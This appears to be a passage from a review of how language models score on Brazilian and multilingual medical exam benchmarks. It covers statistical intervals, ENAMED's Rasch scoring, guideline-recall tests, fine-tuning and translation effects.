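D'addario extracted the questions from published exam papers, repaired scanning errors, compared each question with the official answer key and its later corrections, and removed questions the exam boards had cancelled. To find duplicates, one program stripped out spaces and punctuation and looked for identical text. A second program flagged questions that seemed to mean the same thing in different words, and reviewers decided which to drop. Finally, D'addario checked 82 random questions against the original documents and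 found no mistakes.

Finding no errors in a sample of 82 questions is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.6 percent, or some 200 questions. The check also covered only whether the questions were copied accurately. The Revalida questions go back to 2011, and some of the older answers may no longer match current guidelines, so a model with up-to-date knowledge could be marked wrong. D'addario describes every question as having five options, but Severino and colleagues count four in the Revalida exams of 2020 to 2023, so random guessing would probably score a little more than 20 percent.

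### Overall scores

D'addario tested 21 models without giving them any example questions. The table lists eight of them, with accuracy in percent.

| Model | Revalida | Enare, medical | Enare, multiprofessional | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.7 | 74.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
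| Gemma 3 4B | 45.3 | 43.5 | 53.3 | 46.1 |
| ChatBode 7B | 42.7 | 41.0 | 48.5 | 43.1 |
| Doutor Bode 7B | 40.4 | 39.6 | 50.6 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 33.6 | 37.5 | 35.4 |

The best models were well above the usual pass mark of 60 to 65 percent. Doutor Bode, which Brazilian researchers adapted from a small, older model for medicine in Portuguese, scored about 42 percent. That is far below a pass, though roughly twice the 21.9 percent a model would get by always choosing the most common answer letter.

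D'addario argues that benchmarks built around doctors create an illusion of competence because they leave out the rest of the health team. This argument has to rest on scores in individual fields, because the overall scores don't support it. GPT-4.1's results on the three exams differ by only 2.5 points, and 19 of the 21 models did better on the exam for other professions than on the residency exam for doctors.

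A model's score can move a long way for reasons unrelated to medicine. GPT-4o scored 85.6 percent on D'addario's Revalida questions and 86.8 percent on the 399 that Severino and colleagues used, but Bessa and colleagues reported an average of 63.9 percent on 771 Revalida questions, many of them presumably the same ones. Two of the researchers in Bessa's group had each submitted the questions to the chatbot by hand, and the agreement score for GPT-4o's answers fell as low as 27 percent on one exam paper. When the group later asked GPT-4o to explain its reasoning, it got 76 of 86 questions right on the 2024 paper, or 88 percent. The group doesn't establish what went wrong in the first round, but a gap of more than 20 points between research groups can't reflect what GPT-4o knows about Brazilian medicine.

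Comparisons with people need similar care. Severino and colleagues say that ten of their 31 models did better than "human level", which they put at 67 percent, the highest pass mark of the four years. Because so few candidates passed, the average candidate presumably scored lower.

### How uneven is GPT-4.1's knowledge?

D'addario's main finding is that GPT-4.1's knowledge is "spiky", with near-perfect scores in some fields and barely passing ones in others. Many of these fields have fewer than 100 questions, so the first check is how much of the variation is due to chance.

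A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit reasonably well with an observed score. The simplest formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for small samples and for scores near 100 percent. For 77 right out of 78 it produces a range that ends at 101 percent. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

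Here *p* is the share of correct answers, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96. The *z*² terms pull the estimate strongly towards 50 percent when *n* is small, but this effect nearly disappears as *n* grows. For neurosurgery, with 15 of 25 correct, the interval is centred on 59 percent and extends 18 points either way.

| Field | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmology | 77 of 78 | 98.7% | 93–100% |
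| Pathology | 80 of 82 | 97.6% | 92–99% |
| Occupational therapy | 75 of 79 | 94.9% | 88–98% |
| Nursing | 72 of 78 | 92.3% | 84–96% |
| Family, preventive and community medicine | 118 of 146 | 80.8% | 74–86% |
| Paediatrics | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |
| Pharmacy | 56 of 74 | 75.7% | 65–84% |
| Social work | 54 of 79 | 68.4% | 57–78% |
| Orthopaedics | 54 of 79 | 68.4% | 57–78% |
| Neurosurgery | 15 of 25 | 60.0% | 41–77% |

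Accuracy really does differ between fields. The intervals for ophthalmology and social work are 15 points apart. If GPT-4.1's true accuracy in neurosurgery were the 86.5 percent it scored on the whole medical exam, it would get 15 or fewer of 25 questions right about once in a thousand tries. Across around 50 fields, chance would produce a few unusual results, but probably not one that unlikely.

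The order of the weak fields is much less certain. Neurosurgery has the lowest score, but its interval overlaps with those of social work, orthopaedics, pharmacy and paediatrics, so it may not be the weakest. The data support the looser claim that GPT-4.1 was clearly worse in a handful of fields than in ophthalmology or pathology.

These scores don't show whether the model did worse because it lacked knowledge. D'addario suggests that training data contain too much specialised medicine from rich countries and too little community care, which would explain the low scores in social work and family medicine, and cites AfriMed-QA's uneven results by specialty in support. But the same pattern would appear if the questions in those fields were harder. The paper doesn't report human candidates' scores by field, which would show whether neurosurgeons also find the neurosurgery questions hard, or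 include an English version of the questions, which would show whether Portuguese is part of the problem. The explanation also doesn't fit all the professions, because nurses and occupational therapists work in the SUS too, and GPT-4.1 scored above 90 percent in both fields.

### ENAMED and item response theory

In 2025 Brazil's education ministry, MEC, created ENAMED, an annual exam that every final-year medical student has to take. Inep runs it with Ebserh, and doctors can use their results to apply for residencies through Enare. The first exam, on 19 October 2025, had 100 questions and more than 96,000 registrants, according to ABMES (2026), an association of private universities. Unlike HealthQA-BR, ENAMED has results from a large group of people who answered the same questions. Inep (2026) reports that 67 percent of the 39,257 final-year students reached the required standard, as did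 81 percent of the other 49,766 people who took the exam.

Inep scores the exam with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a person's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. ENAMED uses the simplest member of the family, the Rasch model, which also appeared in the Stanford analysis of AfriMed-QA. The chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*b* − *θ*))

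where *θ* is again ability and *b* is difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50 percent. The scale has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is at *θ* = −0.40. A candidate exactly at the pass mark has an 83 percent chance on an easy question with *b* = −2 and a 20 percent chance on a hard one with *b* = 1.

Turning an exam paper into a score takes three steps:

1. For any given ability, add up the chances of a correct answer over all the questions. The sum is the number of correct answers to expect from someone with that ability.
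2. Find the ability at which this expected number equals the number the candidate actually got right.
3. Convert the ability to exam points, with *θ* = −0.40 set to 60 points.

Unlike plain accuracy, these scores can be compared across exams from different years. If next year's questions are harder, a candidate of the same ability will get fewer right but should receive the same score. Inep therefore keeps the pass mark at 60 points every year, while the number of correct answers needed to reach it can change.

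Correia, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Class of LLMs*, applied this method to 22 models. They used Inep's difficulty values and the 90 questions that counted towards the official score. They replaced images with written descriptions in the three questions that had them.

| Model | Right, of 90 | ENAMED score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89 | 137.2 |
| GPT-5 | 88 | 131.9 |
| Sabiá 4 | 84 | 110.3 |
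| GPT-5 nano | 78 | 95.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 69 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 | 70.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 53 | 62.6 |
| DrBode | 42 | 51.4 |

Sixteen models reached the passing score of about 51 correct answers. Correia and colleagues also graded the models as if they were one medical school's graduating class, which earned a 4 out of 5. This grade means little, since adding a few more small models would have lowered it.

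The Rasch model ranks candidates in the same order as accuracy does, because its ability estimate depends only on the number of correct answers, but it spaces their scores differently. Going from 53 to 54 correct answers adds about one point, while going from 88 to 89 adds more than five, because near a perfect score even a large increase in ability raises the expected total only slightly. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 looks substantial on the ENAMED scale, but the two models differ by only one correct answer.

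GPT-5's ENAMED result is unusually good evidence of knowledge. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, two months before the exam, so it can't have memorised the questions. Models could have memorised Revalida questions, which have been online with their answers for years. But ENAMED is nearly useless for comparing the best models, which already scored almost perfectly on its first edition.

Human and model scores are less comparable than their shared scale suggests. The Rasch model assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Correia and colleagues compared each question's official difficulty with the share of models that answered it correctly and found a correlation of −0.47. It would have been close to −1 if models and people had found the same questions hard. Models often solved questions that were hard for students because they required memorised facts, but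 failed some easy ones that depended on context. A model and a student with the same score can therefore have quite different strengths, and Llama 3.1 8B's 70 points don't show that it could do a graduate's job.

### Shared mistakes

In *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination*, Silva, Roeder and colleagues also gave the same exam to ten systems, five times each, shuffling the questions and options each time. They call it ENAMED 2026, but they submitted the paper in December 2025 and their question 77 matches the one in the October 2025 exam. They scored 99 questions, leaving out only one, which Inep had cancelled.

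Charcot, a Brazilian system for medicine in Portuguese, scored highest, at 97.0 percent. GPT-5 scored 94.3 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 93.9, Claude Opus 4.1 91.9 and GPT-4o-mini 73.7. Charcot's lead over GPT-5 was fewer than three questions per exam and was not statistically significant.

Charcot's maker, Voa Health, funded the study. Three of the nine authors own shares in the company, including two who work there as engineers, and a fourth is paid to promote its product. The paper discloses these ties and says the company had no role in the design or analysis. A bigger problem is that Voa Health keeps Charcot's training data and methods secret, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Charcot did well because it was trained on Brazilian guidelines, because it looks them up, or because it had access to material about the October exam by the time of the test.

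Silva and colleagues also found nine questions on which at least three systems chose the same wrong option in all five runs. On one, about respecting the health knowledge of Indigenous people, all ten systems disagreed with the preliminary answer key, and Inep later changed the key to the answer the systems had chosen. The table describes five of the other eight, including the cervical screening question from Correia and colleagues' analysis.

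| Case | Expected answer | Common mistake | Systems, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis patient who had abandoned treatment, with conflicting test results | Culture and drug-sensitivity tests | Restart the standard drugs or repeat the rapid test | 7 |
| Fluid around the lung, probably from tuberculosis | Ultrasound and a sample of the fluid | CT scan and chest drain | 8 |
| Pregnancy that needs high-risk prenatal care | Malaria in the third trimester | Twins with separate placentas | 7 |
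| Short stature in a child | Familial short stature | Constitutional delay of growth | 7 |
| Low-grade changes on a first cervical smear at age 32 | Repeat the smear in six months | Colposcopy, a closer examination of the cervix | 3 |

The cervical screening question is the clearest example of a rule specific to the SUS. The Brazilian guideline recommends waiting, though immediate colposcopy is defensible under some other countries' guidelines. Correia and colleagues found that every model that got the question wrong chose colposcopy. They suggest that these models had learned from a mixture of international guidelines, which seems right. Only three of the ten leading systems tested by Silva and colleagues made this mistake consistently, compared with six of the seven smaller open models they tested separately.

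Some shared mistakes involve general medicine rather than knowledge specific to Brazil, such as the difference between familial short stature and delayed growth, which is standard paediatrics. In Correia and colleagues' study, many models also recommended an antibacterial drug for what was clearly a yeast infection. Faulty questions may explain some of the errors too. GPT-5 missed two of the 90 questions in Correia and colleagues' study but about five of the 99 in Silva and colleagues' study, even after the correction to question 77. Part of the difference may come from the nine extra questions, which Inep had left out of the official scoring.

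### Tropical diseases and local rules

In *Beyond English Benchmarks*, Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models struggle with diseases common in Brazil, using 2,892 published case reports from 28 Brazilian medical journals. The model reads the patient's history and test results and names the diagnosis, and another language model judges whether it matches the published one. In the Portuguese versions, all four models did better on the 219 cases of tropical and endemic diseases than on the full set. DeepSeek R1, for example, diagnosed 60.1 percent of these cases correctly, compared with 54.1 percent of all cases.

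With 219 cases, a difference of six points could be chance, and a third of the cases were tuberculosis, which doctors see all over the world. The reports had also been online for years before the test, though Souza and colleagues found that accuracy didn't depend on the year of publication. Still, a serious gap in knowledge of tropical disease should have produced a difference in the opposite direction. Textbooks everywhere describe dengue and Chagas disease, which may be why models recognise them, as with AfriMed-QA's question on sleeping sickness.

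Models seem to have more trouble with what doctors in the Brazilian health system should do after a diagnosis. Correia and colleagues found that Sabiá 4 and its smaller version, which the Brazilian company Maritaca AI trained on Portuguese text, beat larger foreign models in public health, where many answers depend on SUS law and administration. This result fits that explanation, but the category had only six questions, so one answer changes a score by about 17 percentage points.

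Paediatrics was the models' weakest field on ENAMED, with an average of 58 percent over 17 questions, and one of GPT-4.1's weaker fields on HealthQA-BR. But in *Assessing Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering in Portuguese*, Abrantes (2025) tested GPT-4o on Portugal's 2023 residency exam, and paediatrics was its best field, with all 23 questions right under four of five prompts. This result makes a general weakness in paediatrics, or in paediatrics in Portuguese, less likely. GPT-4o is stronger than most of the models in the ENAMED average, which accounts for some of the difference. The rest could come from Brazilian content such as vaccination schedules, or from harder questions.

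### Testing recall of the official guidelines

Abonizio and colleagues measured local knowledge more directly, with two tests built from all 178 clinical guidelines available from the Ministry of Health in March 2026.

HealthBench-BR has 1,780 statements, ten per guideline, which the model must label true or false. It is unrelated to OpenAI's HealthBench and contains no conversations. GPT-5.2 wrote the statements in pairs, one faithful to the guideline and one with an important detail changed, such as the dose, the way of giving the drug or the interval between check-ups. If a guideline required a blood test every three months, the false version might say every six. Guessing earns 50 percent, so a score of 79 percent is equivalent to having the right answer for about 58 percent of the statements and guessing the rest.

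PCDT-QA is named after the Portuguese abbreviation for the ministry's clinical protocols. It has 890 open questions, five per guideline, on topics such as who qualifies for a treatment or what dose a child should get. GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong.

The researchers used half of the guidelines for training and half for testing. The table gives the results on the test half, in percent.

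| System | HealthBench-BR | PCDT-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning setting | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.6 | 70.3 |
| Google AI Overview | 70.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 59.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained on the guidelines | 83.9 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original, with guideline search | 87.9 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained, with guideline search | 94.0 | 93.3 |

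Leading models got at least a fifth of the questions wrong on both tests, although models of the same generation scored almost perfectly on ENAMED. The exams cover what every graduate should know, while the guidelines include eligibility rules and doses for conditions that many doctors seldom treat. A Brazilian doctor would look these up, and might well score below 80 percent from memory. The results are therefore good evidence that models don't reliably remember SUS rules, but they don't show that doctors remember the rules better, or that models know American guidelines better. An equivalent test on American guidelines would settle whether models know those better. The answer key may also contain errors, since a language model wrote the statements.

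Exactly half of the statements in HealthBench-BR are false, so an unbiased system should answer "true" about half the time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "true" to 63 percent and Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above Google's search results, to 70 percent. Someone who types a wrong dose into Google to check it is therefore more likely to get it confirmed than the accuracy figure suggests. AI Overview also gave no answer to 12 percent of the statements, and its score excludes them.

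### Training a model on the guidelines

To see whether training could fix the problem, Abonizio and colleagues started with Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba. The guidelines contain only about 5.4 million tokens (word fragments) after the researchers shortened the longest ones. Because this is little text for training, they had four other language models rewrite it as paraphrases, encyclopaedia-style articles, and questions with answers, about 70 million tokens in total. They then trained Qwen on all of it. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model each time it correctly judged a true-or-false statement from the training half and gave at least 50 words of reasoning.

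Most of the gain on open questions came from the first stage, which raised the PCDT-QA score from 27.9 to 86.3 percent. With rewrites from only one model instead of several, the score reached 66.3 percent. On the true-or-false test, the model scored 71.1 percent after the first stage and 83.9 percent after reinforcement learning. The first stage also biased the model toward answering "true", which it did 59 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 53 percent.

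The trained Qwen model beat every leading model in the comparison, but it had a likely advantage. Its question-and-answer texts came only from the training half of the guidelines, but the paraphrases and articles covered all 178, so Qwen had been trained on the guidelines in the test half and the other models may not have been. The comparison fairly tests whether a model can learn a set of documents, but it isn't evidence that Qwen would handle a guideline absent from its training or that it reasons better than Gemini.

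Untrained Qwen scored 87.9 and 86.7 percent on the two tests when given the ten most relevant guideline passages for each question, slightly better than the trained model without the passages. Combining search with training gave the best results on both tests, though on the true-or-false test the training had to include reinforcement learning. With the passages, a model that had only the first stage of training scored 94.8 percent on the open questions but 71 percent on the true-or-false test, far below the untrained model, apparently because it relied on its memory rather than the text.

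The first stage of training also lowered Qwen's accuracy on HealthQA-BR from 67.8 to 63.3 percent and its score on an instruction-following test from 79.7 to 69.3. Mixing ordinary web text into the training reduced the loss on HealthQA-BR to about two points but lowered the PCDT-QA score by six points. For a clinic that wants a small model to follow SUS guidelines, search looks like the better first step. It doesn't change the model's other knowledge, and when the ministry revises a guideline, someone only has to replace the document.

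## The same questions in different languages

HealthQA-BR tests knowledge of Brazilian medical practice in Portuguese, so a low score could reflect a gap in language or in knowledge. Researchers can tell these apart by giving one model the same question in two languages. For example, they could ask it in English and in Swahili how metformin, a diabetes drug, lowers blood sugar. The model could answer correctly in both languages, only in English, only in Swahili, or in neither.

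| English | Swahili | Likeliest explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has the knowledge and can use it in both languages | Lucky guesses |
| Right | Wrong | Language gap: the model has the knowledge but can't use it in Swahili | Poor Swahili translation, lucky guess in English |
| Wrong | Right | The model learned the fact from Swahili text | Poor English translation, lucky guess in Swahili |
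| Wrong | Wrong | Knowledge gap | Wrong answer key, or a question that is hard for everyone |

Guessing makes these outcomes harder to interpret. A model that guessed at random on a four-option question in both languages would be right in both 6 percent of the time, in exactly one 38 percent of the time and in neither 56 percent of the time. A single question is weak evidence, so researchers compare rates over hundreds or thousands of questions.

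The comparison is more informative if the test includes both neutral questions, like the one on metformin, and questions tied to a region, such as when cervical screening starts in Kenya. If a model loses 12 points on neutral questions when switching from English to Swahili, that loss measures its difficulty with Swahili. If it loses 16 points on the Kenyan questions, the extra 4 points represent local facts it can recall in English but not in Swahili. If it does badly on the Kenyan questions in both languages, it probably never learned the facts.

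### Sensitive and neutral questions

The split between regional and neutral questions goes back to *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024), which examined what developers measure when they translate MMLU. For the paper, 200 annotators reviewed 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. At least three annotators read each question and marked whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators chose the same one of these labels.

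By this standard, 28 percent of the questions were sensitive. Among those tied to a single region, 64.5 percent concerned North America and 20.4 percent Europe. Compared with their ranking on a mixed sample, 14 models changed order 5.7 times on average on the sensitive questions and 3.4 times on the neutral ones.

The annotators judged most medical questions neutral, including all 50 from clinical knowledge, so translations of MMLU's medical subjects are a reasonable way to measure a language gap. But even with no sensitive questions among those 50, up to about 6 percent of the subject could be sensitive. The annotators may also have missed some, since a question about when to start a treatment looks neutral to a reader who knows only one country's guideline.

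### GlobMed-Bench: 12 languages

GlobMed-Bench, the test in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, combines six existing question sets containing 9,670 test questions. MedQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) are English exam sets, while HeadQA and MedExpQA come from Spanish exams. In BioNLI and MedNLI, the model judges whether one statement follows from another. Each of the 56 models answered every question five times in each of the 12 languages, with instructions in the same language.

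One language model drafted each translation with the help of a medical dictionary, a second reviewed the draft and a third wrote the final version. The dictionary covered eight languages, none of them African. Medical experts then rated samples of 300 translations in six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Wolof or Zulu.

The table shows accuracy on HeadQA in one of the five runs.

| Model | Spanish (original) | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
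|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.5 | 88.1 | 88.7 | 83.2 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 90.7 | 90.1 | 86.9 | 79.9 | 71.6 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 87.8 | 84.3 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 37.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.2 | 85.5 | 70.8 | 50.3 | 44.6 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.8 | 81.5 | 71.6 | 62.4 | 52.4 | 23.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.0 | 86.5 | 78.1 | 66.8 | 51.0 | 17.9 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 71.2 | 73.9 | 31.9 | 23.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

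These are mostly language gaps. GPT-4o answered 89 percent of the questions correctly in Spanish and 62 percent in Yoruba, so it got at least 27 percent of them right in Spanish but wrong in Yoruba. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 80 percent of the same Yoruba questions and 77 percent of the Wolof ones correctly, so the translations must have kept most of the medical content, and poor translation can't explain most of GPT-4o's drop.

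The lowest scores, such as MedGemma's 17.9 percent and OpenBioLLM's 10.4 percent in Wolof, are below the 20 percent or more that guessing would earn. As with Gemma 2 2B on AfriMed-QA, the scoring program probably couldn't extract an answer from many of the replies, perhaps because the models didn't understand the Wolof instruction to reply with a letter. Scores this low show that a model is useless in Wolof, but they don't measure its medical knowledge.

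On BioNLI, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 50.2 percent in English and 70.9 in Yoruba, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.4 in English and 69.3 in Wolof. Neither model can plausibly read Yoruba or Wolof better than English. BioNLI has only two options, so a model that understands little may choose the same one nearly every time and score well if that option is usually correct. The overall averages in GlobMed-Bench include BioNLI, so the exam questions are a better guide to the language gap.

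The gaps between languages also depended on the language in which the test was written. On the tests originally in English, models scored significantly lower in most other languages, including widely used ones such as French and Japanese. On the Spanish tests, the differences among widely used languages were much smaller. Contamination may be part of the reason. A model that saw MedQA's questions and answers in English during training has an advantage in English that it lacks in Japanese.

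### Medical models and other languages

Medical training raised some models' scores across languages and lowered others. MedGemma 27B averaged 64.8 percent on GlobMed-Bench, against 58.8 for Gemma 3 27B, the general model it builds on. Most HuatuoGPT-o1 models, medical versions of Qwen and Llama, gained less than four points. Five medical models, including both sizes of OpenBioLLM, scored lower than the general models used for comparison, some by more than 20 points.

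OpenBioLLM's losses were largest outside the major languages. On HeadQA it was 12 points behind Llama 3.1 70B in English and 39 points behind in Swahili. Its developers trained it mainly for medicine in English, which could have weakened its other languages, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because OpenBioLLM builds on the older Llama 3. Formatting probably also explains some of the loss, as it did on AfriMed-QA, where OpenBioLLM gave unreadable answers.

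GlobMed also trained small models on translated medical questions in all 12 languages. Qwen3 4B's average score rose from 43.8 to 62.2 percent and MedGemma 4B's from 42.0 to 57.3, with the largest gains in the African languages. The training data included the training halves of the test sets, so part of the improvement must come from familiarity with the types of question.

To check whether the gap extends to conversations, the researchers translated 30 HealthBench conversations into five languages and again found lower scores outside English. But a model grader scored the English replies, while pairs of medical experts scored the replies in the other languages. The gap between the English and Swahili scores therefore reflects both the model's weaker Swahili and any difference in how strictly the model and the experts graded.

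### HealMed: what happens when experts correct the translation

A model can get a question wrong in Zulu because the question was badly translated. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having experts correct GlobMed's translations and comparing scores before and after. HealMed has 1,000 examples in each of nine languages: English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. One medical expert corrected each translation and a second checked the correction, both fluent in English and the other language. Twenty-three experts took part over two years.

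Averaged over 14 models, accuracy on the multiple-choice and inference questions was lower than in English in all eight other languages.

| Language | Points below English | Average shift after expert correction, up or down | Words that experts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 | Smaller than in Thai, Swahili and Zulu | 12.1%, 1.0%, 2.7% |
| Chinese | 6.5 | Smaller than in Thai, Swahili and Zulu | 5.2% |
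| Japanese | 6.1 | Smaller than in Thai, Swahili and Zulu | 5.7% |
| Thai | 5.9 | 4.9 | 9.1% |
| Swahili | 15.4 | 3.8 | 1.8% |
| Zulu | 28.9 | 5.8 | 1.1% |

The correction raised some scores and lowered others. In Zulu, the average shift is only a fifth of the gap, so bad translation can't be the main cause. In Thai, the shift is nearly as large as the gap, so a score from machine translation alone is hard to interpret.

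Chen and colleagues conclude that translation quality materially affects the results, but some of the shift is probably noise. The experts changed only 1.1 percent of the words in Zulu and 9.1 percent in Thai, yet the Zulu scores moved more. Each language has 600 multiple-choice and inference questions in six sets of about 100. Two rounds of blind guessing on 100 four-option questions would differ by nearly five points on average, even with identical text, and weak models guess a lot in Zulu. This noise doesn't cancel out, because the shifts are averaged by size regardless of direction. Running each version several times would show how much of the shift comes from the translation.

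The gap was much smaller for the strongest models. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged between 79 and 84 percent in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, at most 5.5 points below their average in the other six languages. No open model exceeded 60 percent in those three languages. Two open models, Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B, had nearly the same overall accuracy but gaps of 26.8 and 9.7 points. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which one to use in Swahili. The three medical models had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points.

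A model graded replies to open-ended questions from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.31 in the six better-resourced languages and 4.35 in the other three, while all eight open models scored lower in those three. The grader marked terminology problems in half of the Swahili replies and 64 percent of the Zulu ones.

The researchers checked the grader against medical experts on 45 replies each in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Its scores were close to the experts' in Thai but 0.76 points too low in Japanese. The average drop from English to Japanese was at most 0.27 points, so the grader's low scoring could account for all of it. The researchers did not check the grader in Swahili or Zulu, where the drops were much larger (0.94 and 1.26 points).

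Good medical translation also depends on how doctors in a country talk. The Japanese clinician the researchers consulted preferred Japanese for most terms but kept English abbreviations for blood tests and scans. A Thai clinician kept English for many more terms, because some have no authoritative Thai version. A translator who puts every word into Thai could therefore make a question harder for a Thai doctor to read.

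### INCLUDE-2.0: questions written in the original language

GlobMed-Bench and HealMed start from English or Spanish questions. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, worked in the opposite direction. They collected more than 220,000 exam and licensing questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, and had GPT-5.5 translate each into English. GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into four types:

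- **Region-agnostic:** the answer is the same everywhere, as with a biochemical mechanism.
- **Region-conditional:** the answer depends on the country, as with rules on prescribing.
- **Region-anchored:** the fact is about one place but widely documented. AfriMed-QA's question on sleeping sickness and tsetse flies would fit.
- **Region-embedded:** the fact is about one place and appears mostly in local sources, as with folk practices.

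Two human annotators sorted a sample of 100 questions by type and agreed on 76, and GPT-5.5 matched a human's label about 80 percent of the time. The boundaries between types are therefore fuzzy, but the labels are usable for averages over thousands of questions.

The table shows accuracy on two of the types, averaged over all languages.

| Model | Agnostic, original language | Agnostic, English | Embedded, original language | Embedded, English |
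|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.3 | 71.6 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

The leading models did better in the original language than in English, the reverse of the HealMed result. Part of the reason may be that translation lowers scores in either direction. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points lower in English even on region-agnostic questions, although its knowledge of general science is presumably at least as good in English as in any other language. On region-embedded questions, it scored 11.9 points lower. The larger drop suggests that models recall local facts more easily in the local language, but local terms are also the hardest to translate, and not all of the English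 versions were checked.

Most open models still did better in English. To find out why, Romanou and colleagues measured how often a model answered a question correctly in English but incorrectly in the original language, and compared the rates for regional and region-agnostic questions. The rate for regional questions was higher by at most 5.8 points. The open models therefore struggled mostly with the languages, and only slightly with regional facts that they could recall only in English. Larger open models scored higher, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that size narrows the gap between languages.

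They also looked for questions that the models as a group answered no better than chance in both languages. These made up 13.6 percent of the regional questions. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. Failure in both languages best indicates missing knowledge, and the same two countries dominate AfriMed-QA's expert questions. But the result doesn't establish whether models lack Ghanaian or Nigerian medical knowledge, because INCLUDE-2.0 covers 29 fields, the largest of which is language and linguistics. A question on Twi grammar may also make little sense in English.

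INCLUDE-2.0 has 13,326 questions in medical sciences and 538 in allied health, about 6 percent of the total. Its main results compare types of knowledge, languages and countries rather than subjects, so they include no health score. The researchers plan to publish every model's answer to every question, which would let anyone apply the four-outcome test to the health questions alone.

### Reasoning partly in English

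If a model knows the medicine in English but can't use it in Swahili, it might help to have the model reason in English. Gao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MED-COREASONER*, developed a method that does so without giving up the local language:

1. The model translates the question into English.
2. It reasons through the question separately in English and in the original language.
3. It reduces each line of reasoning to an ordered list of medical concepts, such as "severe frostbite" followed by "dry gangrene".
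4. A program keeps the whole English list and adds each local concept whose similarity to some English concept is above 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.
5. The program retrieves relevant passages from medical reference works in both languages, and the model writes its answer in the original language.

The researchers tested the method on 1,505 medical questions from Global MMLU in eight languages. The table compares French and Swahili.

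| Model | French, alone | French, with the method | Swahili, alone | Swahili, with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.3 | 88.5 | 79.2 | 87.6 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 85.4 | 76.1 | 81.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 68.1 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 79.4 | 80.3 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

For three of the four models, the gap between French and Swahili shrank considerably. GPT-5.1's fell from 7 points to 1. GPT-4o scored only 77.9 percent in Swahili when it had step-by-step reasoning and the same reference works but not the merged lists, so retrieval alone doesn't explain the gain. Qwen gained nothing in Swahili on this test, though it rose from 27 to 39 percent on a harder one.

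The test favours translating into English, however, because Global MMLU's questions were originally written in English. A model that translates the Swahili version largely recovers the original, which it may have seen in training. This would not happen with a question first written in Swahili.

The fourth step also works against one of the method's aims. The local reasoning is meant to contribute knowledge that the English reasoning lacks, but the program discards any local concept that is too different from everything on the English list. It could easily discard a herbal remedy or a national screening programme. A better rule might be to keep such concepts and look for evidence about them.

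To test more than multiple choice, the researchers built MultiMed-X, which has 200 open questions and 150 inference questions in each of seven languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Two physicians or senior medical students revised each machine translation, except in Yoruba, where one did. Scores also improved on this test, but GPT-4o graded the open answers, and HealMed's Japanese results give reason to be cautious about a model's grades in less common languages.

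### When answers should differ

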